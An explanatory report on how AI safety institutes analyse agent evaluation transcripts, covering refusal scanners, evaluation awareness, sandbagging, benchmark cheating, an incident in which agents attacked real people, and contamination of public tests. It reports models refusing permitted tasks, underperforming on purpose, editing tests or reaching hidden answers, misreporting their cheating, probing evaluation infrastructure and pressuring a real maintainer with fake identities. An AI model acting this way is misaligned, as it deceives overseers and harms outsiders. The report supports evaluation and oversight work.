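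AISI's researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a bug or weak elicitation. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts. Finally, they searched for key phrases and had another model, GPT-4.1, check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". Checking one message at a time was more reliable than giving GPT-4.1 a whole transcript.

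The worst fault involved a model labeled B4, which did little except refuse in about 30 percent of its attempts, usually by entering an apology in the flag-submission tool. The scaffold treated each apology as a wrong flag and prompted the model to try again. B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. Without the transcripts, the refusals would have looked like long, failed efforts to solve hard problems.

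| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | The standard apology appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's |
| Warning from the developer's usage policy | 31% of B5's transcripts |
| Giving up, or asking the user for help | 20 to 60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 on ten unsolved tasks |
| Replying without calling a tool, against instructions | More than 25% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 |

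AISI also found that developer A's reasoning models used hardly any reasoning tokens, even with reasoning effort set to "high". Some models wrote long messages when they gave up. One wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend" and blamed its failure on missing files.

UK AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, says that one agent refused in 10 percent of attempts and another triggered the policy detector in 30 percent. Both figures match B5 in the full study. The shorter account omits B4's much higher refusal rate.

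How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on whether they were random or always occurred on the same tasks. Suppose B4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when it doesn't refuse. If it refuses at random in 30 percent of attempts, its average falls to 35 percent, but it will still solve the task at least once in ten attempts 99 percent of the time. If it always refuses the same 30 percent of tasks, its score can't exceed 70 percent however many attempts it gets. AISI said B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but did not fix the set-up and rerun the tests.

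The study is also limited because GPT-4.1 checked only a small set of transcripts and did not read the models' private reasoning. AISI spot-checked the labels but did not measure their error rate. Checking ten failed attempts from each model for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts at the same rate would cost about £2,100 per statement.

UK AISI recommended that evaluators look for evidence against their own results, check those results by several methods, and publish what they find. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI later added real-time monitoring of tests, tightened internet access and reassessed its test designs after agents in a cyber evaluation took action against real people.

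### Building a scanner in seven steps

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organizations published a common procedure for analyzing transcripts. They call any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts a "scanner". It can be a search for a phrase or a prompt for an AI model. Their main example is a scanner that looks for refusals.

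The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. In the example, agents had made ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores. In the second step, they put the transcripts into a database, removed incomplete runs and checked that every model had the same number of attempts.

The third step is to read some transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some at random and adding odd-looking ones, such as very short successes or attempts that stopped at a limit. When Cybench scores were lower than expected, the researchers found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

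In the fourth step, the researchers narrowed their general worry to a question about refusals and listed the signs to look for. In the fifth, they wrote a prompt for an AI model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. The scanner had to read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

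In trial runs on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers made its role clearer. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking a scanner to explain its decision before giving a label and to cite the relevant messages, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

In the sixth step, evaluators compare the scanner's labels with human labels. One careful person may be enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call failed, but judgments of harm or tone need several people. Ideally, no one sees the scanner's answers before labeling. In the example, the scanner labeled 99 percent of 400 transcripts correctly across the four categories. In the seventh step, evaluators use the results, for instance to rerun attempts that ended in refusal or to test whether some tasks provoke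 more refusals than others.

The 99 percent figure is better as an illustration than as evidence about refusal scanners. Dubois and colleagues say they labeled a quarter of their data, but the 400 transcripts they labeled are about a third of the 1,247 they describe. They also name GPT-5 as the scanner's model and then report results for Claude Sonnet 4. After seeing the errors, they changed the definition of avoidance to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, and tested the new version on the same labeled set. A fresh set would have been a fairer test.

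UK AISI worked with the software company Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool that follows this procedure. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel and includes scanners for refusals, unavailable commands and signs that a model has detected it is being tested. Evaluators can give it a file of human labels to see where a scanner's results differ. CAISI, the American center, helped shape the tool's features, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI had earlier built its own AI reviewers to look for cheating because it had too many transcripts to read by hand.

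### When most flags are false

A scanner can do well against human labels and still mislead when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 transcripts contain a certain behavior. The scanner detects 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

| | Behavior present | Behavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
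| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are real. In general, with prevalence π, detection rate s and false alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

This problem may not show up in validation. Dubois and colleagues sensibly advise including extra examples of rare categories, since a random sample might contain none. But if half the labeled transcripts contain the behavior, 95 percent of this scanner's flags in that set will be correct. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate, will be 0.92 on that set but 0.26 on the full data. Accuracy can also mislead, because a scanner that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on the full data.

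The raw flag rate is also a poor estimate of how common the behavior is. Here it is 5.85 percent, almost six times the true rate of 1 percent. Fiedler tested a correction from medical screening on AI graders. It would recover the true rate if evaluators knew the scanner's exact error rates, but they seldom know the false alarm rate precisely enough. If they estimated that rate from 10 false alarms in 200 clean transcripts, the 95 percent interval would run from about 3 to 9 percent, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to more than 3 percent.

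For rare behaviors, it is better to have people read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. In this example, readers would confirm 90 of the 585 flags. If they also read 300 unflagged transcripts and found no cases, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged transcripts contained the behavior. They would then have read fewer than 900 of the 10,000 transcripts and could put the true prevalence between 0.9 and about 1.8 percent.

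Whether false alarms matter depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for agents that delete databases. A few confirmed cases are enough to show a danger, and people can easily discard the false alarms, so the scanner should miss as little as possible. But a claim that one model refuses twice as often as another requires estimates of how often the scanner raises false alarms and how often it misses refusals for each model.

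### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave differently when they know they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Their results can then be misleading even if the test has no faults. Scout's scanner for evaluation awareness searches for words such as "scenario" or "roleplay" and for guesses about the test's purpose, and records whether these appear only in the model's reasoning.

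Transcripts can show how a model could tell it was being tested. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages had revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". But a model may recognize a test without writing that down, and a model that mentions a test may still behave as it would elsewhere.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that called everything a test would score 100 percent. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from near zero to close to American levels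 within months.

The effect on behavior doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

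*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found a larger effect from a single sentence telling models they were in a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs without that sentence and 7 percent with it, while its predecessor's rate barely changed. This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence also hinted at what the test measured. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the main comparison used one environment.

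Anthropic looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that readings of this activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed behavior or in which direction. A more cautious choice would count the same as a more careless one. Running the same task with and without the cues that reveal a test would give a more useful measure.

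### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on purpose (sandbagging). This is the most worrying reason for a low score when a government wants to know whether a model is dangerous. Sandbagging is sometimes obvious from the transcript. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, which the score alone could not have shown.

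UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest between two AISI teams to test detection methods. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, like the password-locked models METR had proposed for checking elicitation. The other team tried ten ways to identify the underperforming models. Reading transcripts by hand or with automated tools failed because the underperforming models' work looked like that of weaker models. Asking the models to admit to underperforming did not work reliably either. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising but prone to error.

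Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct solution from the same test restored full performance in every case. But training also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less when the goal is to measure capability, because the higher score is the useful one either way. The method requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack, and correct solutions, which are hard to produce for open-ended tasks.

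AISI notes that real sandbagging might be easier to catch than sandbagging a model has been trained to imitate, because a deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to fail. That helps only if the reasoning appears in the transcript. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that help overseers catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One of these is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding to fail a task may take far less reasoning than that, so a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence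 that the model tried its best.

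## Cheating by models during tests

Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is, the opposite of sandbagging. Both institutes have searched their own transcripts to see how often models cheat.

### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman (December 2025), reports on CAISI's search through its past agent tests. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built the task, so that success no longer measures the intended skill. CAISI's *Background* explains that only the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating. An agent that breaks no written rule can still cheat, because its score is just as misleading.

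CAISI distinguishes two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Contamination: finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Contamination: reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |
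| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming: removing checks, or writing code that suits only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (exploiting known vulnerabilities) | Gaming: crashing the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

People confirmed every case that the AI reviewers flagged as a successful cheat. The AI reviewers may have missed other cases, so CAISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

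These rates are shares of all attempts, including failures. If agents succeeded in 20 percent of attempts on CVE-Bench, for example, a cheating rate of 4.8 percent would mean that nearly a quarter of the successes were spurious. The cheating was also concentrated in a few tasks. The private benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

Averaging over five models on SWE-bench Verified hides which of them cheated. CAISI found that all five cases of cheating came from o4-mini, which made one attempt at each of 498 tasks. Its score was therefore about one percentage point too high, while three of the other models gained nothing. That difference is smaller than the sampling error on a test of that size, but it always favors the model that cheats. CAISI warns that loopholes can in effect penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions.

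Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore be due more to good test design than to the model's honesty.

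CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts varied between benchmarks. The results are good evidence that these loopholes existed, but they don't reliably show which model cheats most.

### Closing loopholes and stating the rules

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes three remedies besides reading transcripts. The first is to fix the test. Evaluators can delete files that reveal the answer, protect the files used in scoring, and add checks that the agent can't see. CAISI took its coding tests fully offline. In its cyber tests, agents can install software packages but can visit only approved websites.

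CVE-Bench's developers closed loopholes in a new version, which CAISI said it was adopting. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that two of the fixes lowered agents' success rates. Scores from the old and new versions therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line, because the drop caused by the fixes would look like a decline in ability.

The second remedy is to write clear rules and enforce them. CAISI had never told agents not to look up Cybench answers. Its rules for CVE-Bench, by contrast, were too strict. They banned any search for further details of a vulnerability, even though CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rules allow downloading the source code but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. They also warn that crashing the server by some other means counts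 as a failure.

An unenforced rule can make a comparison less fair because it disadvantages only the models that obey it. CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts if violations are rare. If violations are common, an AI judge can mark those attempts as failures during scoring. Giving the AI reviewers the new prompts, which had clearer rules, also reduced false alarms.

The third remedy is for each benchmark's developers to publish a standard statement of what agents may do and which tools they should have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear instruction, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts that the others had posted. Until then, readers could have compared the scores without knowing that the agents had worked under different conditions.

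### AISI's count of attempted cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that the agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. It counts attempts whether or not they worked, so its results are not comparable with CAISI's much lower rates of successful cheating.

AISI tested five models on capture-the-flag tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. An AI monitor read each transcript and labeled individual actions and the whole attempt. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates from AISI's charts as 14.1 percent of attempts for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

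If each model made 475 attempts, a number consistent with all five percentages, the 95 percent Wilson intervals are about 11 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and 6 to 11 percent for Mythos Preview. The three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat attempts at the same task as independent.

The most common types of cheating were searching online for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Many agents tried more than one.

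AISI saw no clear trend in cheating with model ability and concluded that training methods matter a good deal. However, it had only five models from two developers, so it could easily have missed a moderate trend. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made common benchmarks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible. A stronger model has less reason to cheat on ordinary tasks because it solves more of them honestly, but it can't solve impossible tasks honestly either.

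### Why the rates are lower bounds, and when they might not be

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. To estimate how much, researchers tested the monitor on examples they had identified by hand. That estimate may be too low, since the examples would not include any kind of cheating that people failed to notice.

False alarms can raise the flagged share above the true rate, as with any transcript scanner. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but its post doesn't give the rate of either false alarms or missed cases. The flagged share is a lower bound on the true rate only if missed cases outnumber false alarms.

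When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI notes that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, which clearer rules could reduce.

The models' visible reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they had cheated. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. In 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action. AISI's monitor reads both reasoning and actions, so it may miss more cheating by models that write little reasoning, which could distort comparisons between models.

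AISI says it reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully without being caught. The review can only remove cheating that people recognize, so it can't rule out that some went unnoticed.

As a rough check on such an assurance, suppose 14 of 475 attempts succeeded by cheating, and reviewers had a 90 percent chance of catching each one independently. They would catch all 14 only 23 percent of the time, but on average they would miss just 1.4, which would raise the score by 0.3 percentage points. Careful review is therefore enough for an average over many attempts, even if it isn't perfect. Review offers less protection for a milestone such as a model's first completion of a simulated network, which may depend on one success in ten attempts. Those transcripts are also among the longest, which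 makes them the hardest to check.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on the counting rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which cheating ruined the main result. On its software tasks, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same ReAct scaffold. In some cases the model gained access to hidden tests or to hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

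METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the 50 percent time horizon under two other rules. The three rules give different success rates for a single task with n attempts, of which s are honest successes and c involve cheating. The example in the table has three honest successes, four attempts that involved cheating and three honest failures.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on one task | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
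|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | s/n | 30% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | s/(n − c) | 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | (s + c)/n | 70% | over 270 hours |

Evaluators want to know how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed every time it cheated, and counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded every time. In the example, the success rate without cheating could be anything from 30 to 70 percent.

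Leaving out the affected attempts assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the rest. That assumption is too generous if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. The exclusions also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. That is about 19 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated from METR's earlier results. The interval around the lowest estimate excludes the other two because it reflects chance and the selection of tasks, but not the choice of counting rule. By the lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t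 measure it*.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

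The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and repeat every attempt at the affected tasks. Repeating only the attempts in which the model cheated would tend to inflate the score, as other selective reruns do. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even small changes to the instructions could change the time horizon.

### A task with no solution

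AISI's cheating study also describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept looking for another way to succeed. Eventually it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

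In this case, the broken task lowered the score and also led the model to do something it might not have done on a working task. Evaluators who want to know how often a model cheats in ordinary use should therefore exclude broken tasks from the rate or report them separately.

### The incident of 28 July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case that followed in a different test. The test compared two simulated networks over 122 attempts by seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off.

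In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world.

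The actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The internet access was deliberate, so no agent had escaped from its sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, was most surprised by the report's account of the lack of network restrictions. Given that lack and the missing filters, he thought the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising".

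AISI gave several causes. In some attempts, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's intended scope. But agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI had not told them to stay away from outsiders, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

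Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 attempts, or 21 percent, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Attempts that share material are not independent, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply. Any success would also have been hard to interpret, because a later agent could have built on an earlier one's work.

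UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It committed to require teams to justify internet access, to use monitoring that can block an action during a test, and to check that each task has a working solution. In October, it announced that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing.

### How far a written rule helps

The July agents had no explicit rule against involving outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether such a rule would have stopped the agents by replaying the worst case with simulated tools. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had been relying on and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

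Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 30 percent). The researchers put this rule in a summary, and it might work better in the original instructions.

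They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges that each began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 8 percent or fewer. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because many of their samples mentioned that the challenge might be a test of alignment. Only 2 percent of Mythos 5's samples did.

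The models also held back for different reasons. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while the others mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that stops only at obstacles may go further in a test with fewer of them, so its low rate is less reassuring.

### Open access or a contained test

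AISI gave agents internet access in its tests because real attackers have it. An agent that can't download a common tool may fail a task that any competent hacker could finish, and a government would then underestimate the threat. CAISI's transcripts support part of this argument. Agents most often used the internet to install software, and in cyber tests they also consulted manuals and a public database of factored numbers.

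But open access can also make a test less realistic. An agent that finds a published walkthrough for a practice challenge has shown little about its ability to attack a real company's network, which has no such walkthrough. CAISI cites a test by Scale AI, an AI data company, in which blocking one website that hosted benchmark answers lowered models' performance by about 15 percent. Some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate uses of the site, and reading the transcripts could show how much.

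For most tests, CAISI's list of approved websites is the better compromise, because it keeps the common legitimate uses and removes most opportunities to find answers or reach outsiders. Evaluators can measure how much the list lowers scores by running a sample of tasks with wider access under live supervision. If the score barely changes once they exclude cheating, the list is not making them underestimate the model's ability by much. The agent should be able to continue after a supervisor blocks an action, or the evaluators will face METR's problem of deciding how to count the attempt.

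Simulated websites could restore some realism, but models may recognize that they are fake. In 89 percent of the samples in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI (2026) wrote in its post on the investigation that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Evaluators also need to check that a test meant to run offline has no internet access. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent in that position has some reason to think a real company's server is part of the exercise. Evaluators can catch this error before a test begins by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

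## Private test sets, leaked answers and tests that become too easy

When an agent looks up an answer during a test, the transcript usually shows it. The transcript may not show that a model saw the answer in its training data, because a remembered answer can look like one the model worked out. Public tests are especially exposed to this contamination because their questions and solutions spread across web pages that developers collect for training.

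If a share q of the questions has leaked, and the model succeeds on those at a rate m instead of its true rate p, then

$$\text{observed score} = (1-q)\,p + q\,m$$

If a fifth of a test's questions have leaked, a model that would otherwise score 50 percent but solves 95 percent of the leaked questions will score 59 percent.

A developer can also tune a model to a test's format without seeing the answers. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI ran three mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The prompt only asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. This shows how much a familiar format can raise scores, though it doesn't show that Z.ai tuned the model to these tests.

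The same three tests are also saturated. All five models in CAISI's table scored between 95 and 100 percent on each of them. CAISI estimates ability with a statistical model in which the information from one question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the AI model answers correctly. A question that an AI model gets right 97 percent of the time therefore provides about a ninth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

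A private test set keeps the answers out of training data and makes it harder to tune a model to the format, but it can't prevent saturation. AISI's narrow cyber tasks were private and still became too easy for the best models.

### Which of CAISI's tests were private

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models vary in how clearly they separate public from private tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) announced results from 19 benchmarks. Some were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, but the announcement doesn't identify them or give their results separately.

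In December 2025, CAISI reported eight capability tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and labeled none of them private. One was CVE-Bench, and CAISI had used a private version of it when it studied cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 led Kimi by 15 points on CVE-Bench and by more than 33 on the public Cybench, so if CAISI used that private version again, the private test showed the smaller gap.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks, two of which CAISI describes as held-out and uncontaminated. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A limited number of outside parties may have seen the puzzles in this part. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. The model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI then runs the new program on test cases that the model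 can't see, and the score is the highest percentage it passes.

By the GLM-5.2 assessment in July, PortBench was the only capability test in the main table that CAISI marked as non-public. These are the scores from the two reports on PortBench and two public tests, in percent:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 32 | 44 |
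| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 46 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 48 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90 | 66 | 80 |

The two Chinese models are 4 or 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 18 points behind on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench doesn't prove that they had learned SWE-bench Verified, which is public, because DeepSeek is also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

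Gaps in percentage points also shrink as scores approach 100. Measured in odds, Opus 4.8 has the same advantage over GLM-5.2 on the public SWE-bench Verified as on the private PortBench, about 2.2 to 1. GPT-5.5's advantage grows from about 1.4 to 1 on the public test to 5 to 1 on the private one. These comparisons are rough because PortBench gives partial credit.

The clearest change in ranking is between two American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 scores 6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, and both differences are larger than chance would easily explain. Contamination could partly explain the change, but so could the tasks, since fixing a bug in a large project and rewriting a whole program require different skills.

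An institute could isolate the effect of contamination by writing one large pool of tasks, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The halves would be about equally hard, so a model that later did much better on the published half would probably have learned from it. The institute would need about 480 tasks in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 9-point rise in the earlier example.

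### Two months behind or eight

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed on par with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI attributes the difference to its use of other benchmarks, including non-public ones.

Besides the private questions, the two sets of tests differed in how they were chosen. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't pick tests according to the results. But the chart comparing the two sets shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged. On the other tests in the full table, DeepSeek was within 5 points of Opus 4.6 and often ahead of it.

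The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each of five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so that test could account for up to a fifth of the overall estimate. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 had no abstract reasoning results, so the model's overall lag isn't strictly comparable with DeepSeek's.

Kimi K3 ranked the same against other models on public and private tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both and much worse than the leading American models. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while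 the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

### How far open models trail on AISI's private tasks

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models provides another check, because AISI wrote its own cyber tasks. Combined with CAISI's results, it gives these estimates of how far two open models trailed:

| Model | Tests | Closest match | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
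| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
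| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 |

GLM-5.2's cyber results are the most informative. CAISI used mostly public tests and AISI used private ones, yet both found that the model performed at the level of Opus 4.6. AISI found this at all four levels of difficulty. If leaked answers had raised GLM-5.2's public score by much, it should have fallen behind Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks.

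The lag may be longer on the simulated network because a long attack requires planning as well as hacking skill. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a single hard step may account for much of the gap. AISI saw broadly similar results on its other ranges.

Matching each open model to the nearest closed one may exaggerate the difference too. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a small change in score can make an open model that falls between them seem four months behind on one test and seven on another.

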